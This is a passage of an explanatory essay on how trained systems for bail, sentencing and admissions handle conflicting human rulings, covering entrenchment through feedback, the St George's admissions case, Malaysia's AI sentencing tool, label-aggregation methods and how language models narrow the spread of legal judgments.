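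Counting the applicable precedents and measuring their reliability can give different results when the precedents govern different sets of cases. In c1, the driver had fewer applicable precedents, but courts had followed c4 more consistently in the other cases it governs. Reliability measures only how often courts ruled the same way, so a precedent containing a mistake that every court made would be among the most reliable.

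Reliability can also conflict with legal authority. The roadside data have no dates, so if a supreme court had changed the law, the older rulings would count against its new precedent. Morello and colleagues cite advice to lawyers that the weight of authorities matters more than their number, but their reliability scores don't account for which court made a ruling.

### Conflicts that come from the coding

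Some of these precedents may not really conflict. In *A Bayesian View of the Result Model*, Morello and Ciabattoni (2025) suggest three sources of inconsistency: judges may have different values, a case may be so close that the same judge could rule either way, or the factors used to describe cases may be too coarse. All three appear in the data as rulings that break the expected pattern, so a reliability score can't be used to distinguish them.

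The roadside data contain a clear example of coarse factors. The prosecution won some cases with only the factor "vehicle contents suggest drugs" and lost others in which it had that factor and several more. When Morello and Ciabattoni read the judgments, they found that the factor stood for strong evidence in the cases the prosecution won, such as a powerful smell of marijuana or white powder on the driver, and for weaker evidence in the cases it lost, such as a faint smell or some syringes. As with the two family assault cases in Houston, the courts may have been consistent even though the table made them look contradictory.

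Morello and Ciabattoni expect that splitting the factor into strong and weak evidence would remove the inconsistency. It probably would in this example, though better coding could not remove the disagreement found in the sentencing experiments. The split could also be circular, because the coders took the factors from the finished judgments. If courts that uphold a search tend to call a smell strong, the new factor would partly record the outcome it is meant to explain.

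Splitting can also help only up to a point. Each new distinction gives courts another way to treat two cases as different, so fewer precedents apply to any new case. With enough distinctions, every case would be unique. This would remove the contradictions, but it would also leave the next court with no precedent to follow.

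## How a system in use can entrench one side of a disagreement

Once a court uses a trained system, its recommendations can affect the rulings judges give, and those rulings may become training data for the next version. Methods of reading precedents don't account for this, because they all take the record of rulings as given. The effect matters most when the record is divided. A majority among past rulings might have gone the other way if one busy judge had retired a year earlier. *Entrenchment* means that such a majority becomes harder to reverse because the system recommends its position.

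### Retraining on rulings that the system influenced

Suppose that 1,000 defendants with identical files come before a court each year, and that its judges release 60% of them. A developer trains a pooled model on these rulings. Because 60% exceeds its 50% cut-off, the system recommends release for all 1,000. The judges adopt the recommendation in half of the cases and decide the other half as they always have. They now release 800 people, 500 on the system's advice and 300 on their own judgment. The release rate in the court's record has risen from 60% to 80%, although no judge has changed their mind about defendants like these.

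What happens next depends on the judges. If their own views hold, they keep releasing 60% of the people they consider for themselves, and the total stays at 80% however often the developer retrains the model. But views may drift with the record, for example because new judges learn what is normal from recent rulings. In that case, the judges release 80% of the people they consider for themselves in the second year, which brings the total to 90%, and the third year's total is 95%. A harsh majority grows in the same way. This is the share of defendants who go home:

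| | Before the system | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient majority, judges' views hold | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Lenient majority, judges' views drift | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Harsh majority, judges' views hold | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Harsh majority, judges' views drift | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

With a harsh majority and drifting views, the number released falls from 400 a year to 50. When the judges are almost evenly split, a difference of 20 rulings in the old record can lead to a difference of 510 people released in the system's first year. If the judges release 510 of the 1,000 before the system arrives, they release 755 in its first year, but if they start at 490, they release only 245.

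The growth in this example comes from judges adopting the system's recommendation and then from their views drifting. Retraining doesn't cause it, because the system gives the same recommendation every year. But retraining makes the recommendation look better than it is. A system that always recommends release matches 60% of the original rulings, 80% of the first year's and, if views drift, 95% of the third year's. A developer who tested each new version would see accuracy rise by 35 percentage points, though the system hadn't improved.

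Retraining also fails to correct the system when judges change their minds. Suppose judges adopt the recommendation to release in a share *a* of cases, and would release a share *v* of the defendants they consider for themselves. The share released is then

*a* + (1 − *a*)*v*

The retrained system will recommend detention only if this falls below one half. If the judges have equal caseloads and each has a settled view of these defendants, more than 0.5/(1 − *a*) of them must favour detention before that happens:

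| Cases in which judges adopt the recommendation | Judges who must oppose it before it changes |
|---|---|
| None | More than 50% |
| 10% | More than 56% |
| 30% | More than 71% |
| 50% | Even all of them would produce only a tie |

These figures assume that the developer trains each version only on the latest year's rulings. Keeping older rulings in the data would delay the change further.

A system that recommends an average sentence delays a change in sentencing but doesn't prevent it. In the earlier example, half the judges on a bench would give 6 months and half 24. If the system recommends their average, 15, and every judge moves halfway towards it, the sentences become 10.5 and 19.5 months, so the gap between the judges halves but the average remains 15. If a change in the law then lowers the judges' own average to 9 months, their actual sentences will average 12 months in the first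 year, 10.5 in the second and 9.75 in the third. A yes-or-no recommendation can block a change completely, because it stays the same until the majority in the record flips.

### What uniformity costs, and the case for it

A court loses dissenting rulings first. A judge who releases someone whom most colleagues would detain gives those colleagues a ruling they might follow. Such releases are also the evidence that could show that a harsh majority is wrong, and most of that evidence disappears when releases fall from 400 a year to 50.

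Appeals may also correct fewer mistakes. Before the system arrived, a detained defendant in the harsh court could point to the 40% of similar defendants who were released. Three years later, only 5% are released. An appeal court that asks whether a ruling is within the normal range will find that it is, although the system helped to set that range.

The third loss is the ability to adapt. If a higher court changes the test for release, judges who follow the system's recommendation in half their cases will keep applying the old test in those cases until someone removes the old rulings from the training data.

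One reply is that courts already try to be uniform. Legislatures and appeal courts issue guidelines so that a sentence depends less on the judge. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Mohd Nizam, 2021) describes how New Zealand's Court of Appeal requires judges to choose a starting point that reflects the seriousness of the offence and then adjust it for the offender's circumstances. If making judges more alike were wrong in itself, such guidelines would be wrong too. Disagreement also harms people. In the example, two randomly chosen judges agree on the same file 52% of the time at first, and 68% after the system's first year. If release is the right answer, the system has halved the number of people wrongly in jail.

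This is a good reply to anyone who values disagreement for its own sake. It is weaker as a defence of a trained system, because a guideline gets its authority from someone who writes it, gives reasons for it and can amend it in a day, however many past rulings followed the old version. Nobody chose the majority position that a trained system recommends, and the recommendation stays in place only because of the number of rulings that agree with it, including those it produced. If detention was the right answer in the lenient court, the system has raised the share of wrong rulings from 60% to 80% without anyone arguing for the change.

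The legal scholar Vincent Chiao, whose proposal Mohd Nizam adapts for New Zealand, wants an algorithm to tell judges what sentence their colleagues would typically give, as a psychological anchor that narrows the spread of sentences. Chiao's answer to the worry about change is that judges could depart from the prediction, and their departures would update later predictions. This could work for sentence lengths, though with a delay like the one in the example. But Chiao thinks a judge should depart only when a case is highly unusual, and must explain what makes it so. A judge who thinks the *usual* sentence for an ordinary burglary is too long therefore has no accepted ground for departing, even though the system would need to learn from that disagreement. Chiao intends the duty to give reasons to prevent rubber-stamping, but because it falls only on judges who depart, it makes following the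 prediction the easier option.

### How often judges follow advice

All of this depends on how often a recommendation changes a judge's mind, and the figure of one half was made up. The best evidence on this comes from American bail courts, where the tools predict defendants' conduct rather than judges' rulings.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a city whose judges saw a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant but could overrule the recommendation. From October 2016 to March 2020, judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a 2024 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

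Because the label was the defendant's conduct, the researchers could check whether the overrides were wise. They compared misconduct among the defendants each judge released with misconduct among those the algorithm would have released at the same release rate. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

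In a survey, the weaker judges appeared to give more weight to demographic factors, including race, when they overruled the algorithm, while the stronger ones looked at facts it ignored, such as drug use. The weaker judges also released fewer people after hearing that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, with a drop of about 12 percentage points two work periods later. The stronger judges showed no such reaction. The study covered only 62 judges, according to *Man and machine*, so the findings about the best 10% rest on about six people.

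These results complicate the case for dissent, because many overrides preserved variety in the record without adding useful information, and a system retrained on them would mostly learn noise. But where a model predicts *rulings*, there is no way to tell the good overrides from the bad, because a judge's departure from the prediction counts as an error whether the judge acted out of prejudice or because the majority was wrong.

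The override rates also don't show how often the advice changed a ruling. Judges followed 88% of recommendations to release, but they would have released many of those people anyway. If they would have released 88% without the advice, it may have changed nothing. If they would have released 80%, the same follow rate would mean that they adopted the recommendation in 40% of cases and decided the rest as they would have without it.

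A randomised trial can do better because it compares rulings made with and without the advice. The first such trial in a working court tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American risk score, in 1,891 cases. *Man and machine* reports that judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time. Yet *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) finds no statistically significant difference in wrong decisions, needless cash bail or missed misconduct, and its estimates were relatively precise. *Man and machine* takes this as a sign that such tools have little effect. The trial only partly supports that conclusion, since advice that improved some rulings and worsened as many others would give the same result.

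Laboratory experiments can show directly whether advice changes people's minds. *Man and machine* describes one in which participants changed 7% of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice. The participants were not judges, and nobody's liberty was at stake. But if advice changed 7% of rulings in the invented court, all towards release, the record would go from 60% lenient to 67% in the first year, instead of to 80%. With the same pull and drifting views, it would reach about 78% after three years. About 61% of the judges would then have to oppose the recommendation before retraining reversed it. The system would still entrench the lenient side, but more slowly than in the original example.

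The influence of advice can also change with time and circumstances. In Virginia, the effect of a sentencing tool declined over the years. *Man and machine* finds no sign in the available studies that judges rely on such tools too much. However, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) finds that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in misconduct. Perhaps they wanted protection from blame if a released defendant committed a crime. If so, judges will find it especially hard to reject a harsh recommendation when the public is watching.

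Judges' accounts of how they use these tools are not very reliable evidence. In interviews for *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), judges who used the Public Safety Assessment said that they decided on the details of the case, but several also said that they often deferred to the tool. One came away from training thinking that judges ought to follow it, though the training had only pointed out that nobody could evaluate the tool if judges never followed its recommendations. The economist Alex Albright distinguishes a recommendation from the prediction behind it. This judge's reaction suggests that the difference matters because a recommendation can look like an instruction from the court, unlike a risk score, which is information about the defendant.

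### St George's Hospital Medical School

The clearest documented case of a system copying biased decisions comes from medical school admissions in London. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's, began writing a program to decide which applicants to interview. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened applications and tried to make the program do the same. He wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies between the assessors.

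Franglen adjusted the program until, in 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's grades, according to the medical journal editorial *A Blot on the Profession* (1988). By 1982 the program did all the initial screening. The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surnames and places of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost three on average.

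*A racist episode* (Collier, 2020) describes how Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect in November 1986. He asked an administrator who was using the program to enter one applicant as a white man and then as a woman who was not white. The score rose from 19 to 37. Lower scores were better, so the school would have interviewed the man and rejected the woman. The 18-point gap is the sum of the two penalties.

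Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Of about 2,000 applicants a year, as many as 60 may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race.

The editorial says that the program introduced no new bias but "merely" reflected what was already in the system. That may be right, but the 90–95% figure isn't enough to show it. Sixty applicants are 3% of the total, so even if the program had treated all of them fairly, or been harsher on minorities than the panel, its overall match with the panel might have changed very little. A single formula also replaced assessors who had not always agreed, so an applicant with a foreign name could no longer hope for an assessor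 who ignored surnames.

The program entrenched the bias without any retraining. Franglen had finished it by 1979, and the school kept using it until Collier's discovery. Its origin in past decisions helped protect it. When an internal review found that it gave weight to names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that these rules came from data on earlier admissions and made little difference. Collier recalls that a senior committee saw nothing wrong, and that when the administrator, William Evans, raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep them confidential. The commission criticised staff who did not know what the program contained, as well as those who knew and did not report it.

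Automation also made it possible to prove the bias. An assessor who marked down foreign names could always give some other reason, but Collier could show the program's bias by changing just two entries on a screen. St George's admitted more minority students than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at the Westminster. The editorial found this more worrying than reassuring, because human selectors at the other schools may have discriminated more and left less evidence.

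The commission published its report on 25 February 1988. Four days later a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the findings and had revised its admissions procedures (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988). The school also offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

### Sentencing in Sabah and Sarawak

A sentencing tool in use today learned directly from judges' sentences. Magistrates in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began using it in February 2020 to recommend sentences. Sarawak Information Systems, a company owned by the state government, built it with the judiciary from cases decided between 2014 and 2019. David Wong, then the head of the two states' courts, told SoyaCincau (2020), a Malaysian technology site, that people everywhere complain of one offender getting a year in prison while another only pays a fine. He promised the tool would bring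 consistency.

The tool initially covered rape and drug possession. When Mohd Nizam interviewed the courts' AI committee in August 2021, its members said the tool was available only for drug possession. They had identified the facts that lawyers most often raise in such cases, and a judge could depart from the recommendation if something else mattered.

The tool's design is confidential, so how it deals with conflicting sentences is not public. Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, had to form a hypothesis from what one magistrate's judgment disclosed, and they discuss two standard methods, linear and logistic regression. The choice of method would matter because linear regression would roughly average the conflicting sentences, while logistic regression would estimate the probability of each category of sentence, and the tool could then recommend the most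 likely one.

The judgment concerned a man named Denis, convicted in Kota Kinabalu of possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The tool suggested ten months in prison. According to *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026), a survey by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, the magistrate imposed twelve to deter other offenders, and the High Court later reduced the sentence without explaining why. The Sun's *AI must remain assistive tool, not decision maker, says former judge* (2025) describes what appears to be the same case and reports that the recommendation came with a probability of 54%.

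If 54% is the estimated chance of a ten-month sentence, past courts would have given something else in nearly half of such cases. A magistrate who sees "ten months, 54%" can tell that colleagues are divided, while "ten months" alone looks like the settled answer. Even with the percentage, the magistrate can't tell whether the other 46% were mostly shorter or longer.

Chandran's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022) reports that the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think-tank, analysed cases from the two states and found that judges followed the tool's recommendation in a third of them. In some of the other cases, judges gave a lighter sentence because of mitigating factors, and in some they gave a heavier one because they thought the suggested sentence would not deter people. A third is a low rate for a tool meant to make sentencing consistent,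 and it suggests that magistrates were not simply approving its recommendations.

A magistrate who departs from the tool's advice may still have been influenced by it. If a magistrate would have given Denis eighteen months but gave him twelve after seeing the tool recommend ten, that would count as a departure. Finding out whether the tool narrowed the range of sentences would require comparing the spread for similar offences before and after February 2020. Denis's appeal also raises the question of whether a retrained version would learn from the magistrate's twelve months or the High Court's lower figure. If the training data included only first sentences, the system would keep learning from rulings that a higher court had corrected.

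### From Borneo to the rest of Malaysia

In July 2021 the Federal Court's registrar announced that magistrates' and sessions courts across Peninsular Malaysia would begin using a version of the tool in phases. Magistrates there enter details such as the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and in drug cases the quantity of drugs, and receive a suggested sentencing range. The Blavatnik School of Government says the recommendations come from sentencing patterns in Sabah and Sarawak. Malaysia has described the original tool to the United Nations as a "non-binding guideline for judges", and the peninsular version is officially called "AI-Assisted Sentencing Guidelines".

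That name hides an important difference from an ordinary guideline. If Borneo's courts were harsher or more lenient than those on the peninsula, the tool would pull peninsular sentences towards the practice of two states, even without retraining, and without any appeal court having decided that their practice was better. The tool would settle the disagreement in favour of the region that automated first. The announcement left open whether sentences did differ between the regions.

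Courts on the peninsula have at least shown they can refuse the advice. In a Kuala Lumpur assault case from 2021, the tool proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the magistrate imposed 1,800. The Blavatnik School of Government found few reported cases in which judges disclosed using the tool, and concluded that they treat its answer as a reference point. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025), which announced a study of Malaysian practitioners' views, described the tools as still spreading gradually across the peninsula. In July 2026 Malaysia had no rules specific to AI in criminal proceedings and no systematic training for the judges who use it, although the government was consulting on a general AI bill.

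The developer removed race from the data to reduce bias. Khazanah called such measures valuable but not sufficient, and the St George's case supports that caution, because the program there inferred race from names and birthplaces. Nationality and occupation might similarly indicate race in Malaysia. An official inquiry established this kind of discrimination at St George's, but nobody has documented it in the Malaysian tool.

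Hamid Ismail, a lawyer in Sabah, thought the tool's recommendation for a client was too harsh, and he appealed after the judge followed it. "The AI acts like a senior judge," he told Chandran. He worried that young magistrates would accept its answer without question. He also expected many lawyers not to appeal, which would leave overly harsh sentences in the record. Khazanah found that judges followed the tool in only a third of cases, which counts against his worry about magistrates but does not show how the youngest ones behaved.

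An appeal in Sandakan, also in Sabah, bears on the second. An offender with 0.07 grams of methamphetamine had been sentenced to ten months, as the tool recommended, and argued that this was excessive. In 2025 the High Court upheld the sentence because the magistrate had applied the proper principles and considered everything relevant. The court may well have been right, but its stated reasons concern the magistrate's reasoning, not how the tool arrived at ten months. The tool had also recommended ten months for Denis, who had a seventh of the quantity. The two men's records or circumstances might explain the identical recommendations. To argue otherwise, a defence lawyer would need to know how the tool weighs quantity against everything else. The courts' AI committee told Mohd Nizam that the judiciary plans to own the model so that defendants can see how it works.

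## Training methods that take disagreement into account

The Malaysian magistrate who saw "ten months, 54%" learned of a division that "ten months" alone would have hidden. A system's ability to report such a division accurately depends partly on how its developer handled the conflicting rulings before training. Developers can use several methods, each based on a different assumption about why judges disagree.

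### One set of rulings, seven methods

Suppose a court gives the same 100 bail files to five judges. All five correctly release the same 30 defendants and correctly detain another 30. The other 40 defendants live in hostels. Judges A, B and C detain them all because they distrust a temporary address, while D and E release them all. Suppose also that D and E are right, because people in hostels come to court as reliably as anyone else, but nobody at the court knows this.

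| Method | Label for the 40 divided files | Assumption about the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Use the majority's ruling | Detain | The minority made mistakes |
| Delete conflicting cases | None | The conflict contains nothing worth learning |
| Use the share of votes | 40% release | Every judge's view counts equally |
| Estimate each judge's reliability | Detain | Some judges make more mistakes than others, independently |
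| Model each judge and choose a panel | Depends on the panel | Judges have settled views, and someone may choose among them |
| Trust rulings only where judges agree | Whether released defendants came to court | Judges who agree are right |
| Refer divided cases to a person | Left open | A person can settle what the record can't |

The majority label works well when judges err independently. If seven such judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 87% of the time. But the judges who are wrong about hostels all make the same mistake, so the majority label is wrong in all 40 files.

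Deleting the files on which judges disagreed leaves no hostel residents in the training data. The model will then treat the next hostel resident like whichever other defendants that person resembles. The developer may not notice the problem, because deletion also removes the hard cases from the test data, which makes the system look more accurate.

Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, compared three treatments of conflicting records from 6,172 American defendants. Their system predicted reoffending by letting more specific past cases override more general ones. Averaged over many settings, its accuracy was 49% when they kept the conflicts, 57% when they deleted them and 64% when they used the majority label. On simulated welfare claims, deletion sometimes removed nearly all the cases. These results favour the majority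 label for prediction, but they are little evidence about how to treat dissenting judges. The labels recorded defendants' conduct rather than judges' rulings, and the conflicts arose because the system reduced each defendant to a few yes-or-no features, so people with identical features could behave differently.

### Estimating which judges are reliable

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how often each of several observers is wrong when nobody knows the right answers. It starts by guessing the answers, for example by majority vote. It then scores each observer against those guesses, guesses again with more weight on the observers who scored well, and repeats these steps until the results stop changing much.

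The method can be much more accurate than a simple majority vote. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time, two careless colleagues are each right 55% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 75% of the time. With enough shared cases, the method can learn to give the careful judge's ruling more weight than the other two combined, so that its result always follows that judge and is right 90% of the time.

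In the hostel example, the method makes things worse. Its first guess, the majority vote, is 30 releases and 70 detentions. Judges A, B and C match that guess in all 100 files, while D and E match it in only 60. The method therefore scores A, B and C at 100% and D and E at 60%, the reverse of their true accuracy. Weighting the judges by these scores produces the same guess again, so the process stops.

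The scores then affect new cases. The method calculates

odds of release = (past releases / past detentions) × product over judges of P(ruling | release is right) / P(ruling | detention is right)

Suppose a new defendant's file goes only to A, who favours detention, and to D and E, who favour release. The starting odds that release is right are 30/70, or 0.43. To stop any judge from counting as infallible, the developer adds one imaginary ruling of each kind to each judge's record. A's ruling then multiplies the odds by 0.032, while D's and E's each multiply them by 1.7. The final odds are 0.04, or about a 4% probability that release is right, whereas a simple majority vote would have released the defendant.

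The method makes this mistake because it assumes that, for any given right answer, judges err independently. Under that assumption, two judges are more likely to make the same 40 mistakes than three are, so the method treats the two as wrong. Reliability scores for precedents have the same weakness. More files of the same kind would only increase the method's confidence. A court could correct the mistake by supplying some answers from outside the judges' rulings, such as whether released hostel residents came back.

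The method also needs several judges to rule on the same cases. Panels and paper exercises provide that, but ordinary bail records don't.

### Choosing whose views count

*Jury Learning* (2022), by Gordon and colleagues, lets the people who use a system choose between conflicting views. Its model predicts how each individual labeller would answer. The user then specifies a jury, for instance one with a certain share of women, and the system gives the verdict that such a jury would probably reach. Gordon and colleagues developed the method to detect toxic comments online. When practitioners chose juries, 14% of the system's verdicts changed.

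A panel of judges A, D and E would release all 40 hostel residents, and a panel of A, B and D would detain them all. If the system drew three of the five bail judges at random for each file, D and E would both be on the panel 30% of the time, so the system would release about 12 of the 40. Judges sitting alone would release about 16.

With this method, someone must openly decide how much weight each judge gets, whereas a model trained on pooled rulings weights judges by their caseloads. A website moderating comments can reasonably give more weight to the people whom abuse usually targets. In court, choosing the panel amounts to choosing the judge, which random assignment is meant to prevent. The most defensible panel would probably have the same makeup as the whole bench, but in this example such a panel would repeat the majority's mistake. The method also needs many rulings from each judge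 and a record of which judge made each one.

To fill in missing outcomes, De-Arteaga and colleagues use experts' decisions where the experts are consistent and observed outcomes elsewhere. Usually only one expert sees each case, so they estimate consistency by checking whether the model's prediction depends on decisions by many experts or only a few. If D and E had released real hostel residents, the model would learn from how those people behaved, and this new evidence could show that D and E were right. But the method can't correct a prejudice that all five judges share, or help with divided asylum or custody rulings.

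Referring the 40 files to a person avoids imposing one side's answer on everyone, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. If that person is chosen at random from the same five judges, each hostel resident still has a 40% chance of release. A panel that must give reasons, or an appeal court, would be a better choice because its answer could also settle later cases.

Referral also depends on recognising which cases divide judges. A model may predict 50% because judges split evenly over hundreds of similar defendants, or because its training data includes only three defendants like this one. More data would reduce only the second kind of uncertainty. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates the two kinds for language models that grade other systems' answers, so that developers can decide which items to send to experts. Courts need a careful judge for rare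 cases and a higher court's ruling on questions that have divided judges for years.

### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

One method uses the share of votes as the label. The penalty formula stays the same, but *y* becomes 0.4 for a hostel resident instead of 0 or 1. This records the disagreement, but a share of votes is not the probability that an answer is correct. If seven judges are each right 70% of the time, err independently, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, a vote of five to two makes the majority 93% likely to be right, although its share is only 71%. If the judges share a bias, the majority may be much less reliable than its share suggests. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) criticises researchers who treat vote shares as the proper level of confidence in every field.

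The European Court of Human Rights offers a rare chance to test the method on real judges. Its chambers of seven judges and its Grand Chamber of 17 decide by majority. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024) collected the votes in about 11,000 cases for *Through the Lens of Split Vote*. An applicant may allege breaches of several articles of the convention, so these cases gave 17,604 case-article pairs. Only about 7% of the pairs had a split vote, and a single judge dissented in about 60% of the chambers' split votes.

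Xu and colleagues trained a model based on LegalBERT, a language model for legal text, to predict from the facts whether the court found a breach. They compared the model's probability of a breach with the share of judges who voted for one. The average gap was 25 percentage points on the 1,463 unanimous pairs in the test data and 41 points on the 112 split pairs. On the split pairs, the model probably did worse than one that always answered 50%, which would be off by 36 points on a six-to-one vote and by less on any more even chamber vote.

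Training on vote shares reduced the gaps only to 24.7 and 40.7 points. One likely reason is that the label changed for only about 7% of the pairs, since a unanimous vote gives the same label either way. Temperature scaling, which pulls all of a model's probabilities towards the middle, cut the gap on split votes to 28 points but raised it on unanimous votes to 37, so Xu and colleagues do not count it as an improvement.

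Split cases were harder for the model than unanimous ones. Among the split cases, though, difficulty had almost no correlation (−0.07) with how evenly the judges had divided. Votes divided more evenly when the applicant was a vulnerable person or the accused state was a well-regarded democracy, so part of the disagreement may depend on political context that is missing from a summary of the facts. The experiment used a fairly small, older language model, and 112 split pairs are too few for fine distinctions. The experiment still shows that developers can't assume a model's confidence reflects how divided the judges were.

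### Do large language models reproduce the spread?

Most of the evidence suggests that general-purpose chatbots give much less varied answers than people do, even though they learn from an enormous range of text. That text includes judgments, dissents and textbooks, which might have taught them the variety of judges' views without special training.

In their war crimes experiment, Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of four versions of the appeal. In the version with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for conviction, it upheld the conviction all 25 times, while only 40% of the judges did. They also asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It predicted 18 votes to uphold the conviction in three versions and 17 in the fourth. The share of judges who actually upheld it ranged from 40% in the version above to 100% in the version with the same precedent but an unsympathetic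 defendant. GPT-4o had apparently learned that appeal judges usually uphold convictions and sometimes disagree, but it couldn't predict when they would disagree.

Asking the model to play different judges didn't help either. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a legal fable by Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges reach conflicting conclusions. Asked how those judges would decide the war crimes appeal, it predicted two votes to uphold, two to reverse and one abstention. But when they told it to decide the appeal itself under each judge's philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time.

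*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used an earlier experiment in which 61 federal judges considered a car accident. The injured passenger's pain and suffering came to $750,000, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not. The judges had to choose which state's law applied. Some were given a hypothetical Wyoming case, where the rule was to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. The rest had to follow South Dakota's looser standard, which applies the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experiment's designers took that to be the state where both people lived.

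| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law, as the designers defined it |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs. The share of judges who did so ranged from 18% to 100% across the eight versions of the case. GPT-4.1's average was close to the judges', but it always followed the South Dakota standard and never followed the Wyoming rule, apparently because it always chose the law of the state where both people lived. A model with no variety in its answers can therefore have an overall rate close to the judges'.

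Giving a single answer is an advantage where the law allows only one. Posner and Saran doubt that the law was always so strict in these cases, because the South Dakota standard lets a judge weigh several connections with each state. Only 31% of the judges applied the cap, although the designers' reading of the law required it in 46% of their cases. Some judges may have misread the file, and others may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured person full compensation. If the law did allow more than one answer, GPT-5 repeated one permissible reading 200 times and left out the others.

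A developer can recover some of the disagreement among judges by giving a model a profile of the judge whose views it should adopt. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, tested ten newer models on 110 divided cases from the US Supreme Court. Given only the facts and the legal question, the models sided with the majority 91% of the time. The researchers then added a profile of an unnamed justice, which used the justice's earlier opinions to cover fourteen questions, such as whether law depends on morality. With the profile, the models correctly predicted 41% of the dissenting positions, up from 9%, but their accuracy on the majority's positions fell from 91% to 83%. The models may also have seen these published cases in training, so part of their preference for the majority may come from memorized outcomes.

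Using many different models doesn't reproduce the range of views on a court either. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 40 models to vote in 1,749 Supreme Court cases from 2006 to 2026. The models clustered more tightly than the justices, and none was as conservative as Chief Justice Roberts. The researchers also gave survey questions for voters to three models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. The raw versions were closer to the political centre, while the chatbots were all near strong Democrats. This training may be one reason the models' range of votes is narrower, but three models and a voter survey are weak evidence about judging.

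A panel of models can also miss disagreement among people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the votes of nine models with the answers of 100 people on whether one sentence follows from another. To match the human split, about 19% of the models' votes would have had to change where people mostly agreed, and 35% where people were most divided. Part of that increase is unavoidable with only nine votes, because nine people drawn at random from a crowd divided evenly among three answers would be about 18% off on average. The models were further off than that, which suggests that they tend to vote alike.

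The narrowing also appears with laypeople's legal judgments. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, surveyed 500 people and 26 models about what is reasonable in 25 legal situations. The spread of answers differed detectably between people and models on 20 of the questions, and the models' answers were usually closer together. For example, most models answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home. One exception was how long the government may detain an immigrant before removal, where the models varied more than people did and their median answer was 90 days, compared with 10 for people.

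A model's internal probabilities may preserve some of the disagreement that its answers lose. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which studied the ordinary meaning of legal language, found that one large model's probabilities were weakly related to how far people agreed. But the model's answers were overwhelmingly "not covered", and the relation changed with the wording of the question. Using the probabilities instead of the answers would therefore preserve a little more of the disagreement, but not reliably.

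### Judges' names and the French ban

Methods that score judges or model them separately require data on who gave each ruling, as does checking whether a system has learned one judge's habits. Many court records leave out the judge's identity. In France, Article 33 of the justice reform of March 2019 forbids using the names of judges or court clerks to evaluate, compare or predict their practices.

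France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiles of individual judges could lead to pressure on them and to litigants shopping for a favourable court. The risk of poor statistics also supports the ban. A newspaper could easily call a judge harsh when that judge is just assigned the most serious cases, or blame a presiding judge for a ruling that two colleagues outvoted. A judge who expects a public ranking may also move towards the average, and the court would then lose dissenting rulings even without an automated system.

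On the other hand, the public can't correct differences between judges if nobody is allowed to measure them. Researchers found the large gaps between American asylum judges because they could link each decision to a judge. Lawyers who appear in the same French court every week already know which judges are strict, so the ban mostly disadvantages outsiders and people who can't afford such a lawyer. Zambrano adds that French courts decide about 100,000 disputes a year over where children will live, and that better prediction could make judges' reasoning easier for families to understand.

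For automated systems, the strongest objection to the ban is that it prevents checks on whether a model has learned a judge's habits, but doesn't prevent the model from learning them. A model can learn them from the court and the date even if its developer has never seen the judge's name. Pseudonyms, which Zambrano used, are a reasonable compromise because they allow comparisons without publishing a ranking. They protect judges less well in small courts, where a local lawyer may recognise a judge from the city and a few dates. A court could reduce that risk by publishing only the overall spread and keeping the detailed results and the key to the pseudonyms private, but the public would then have to trust the court to investigate its own judges.

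### A practical audit

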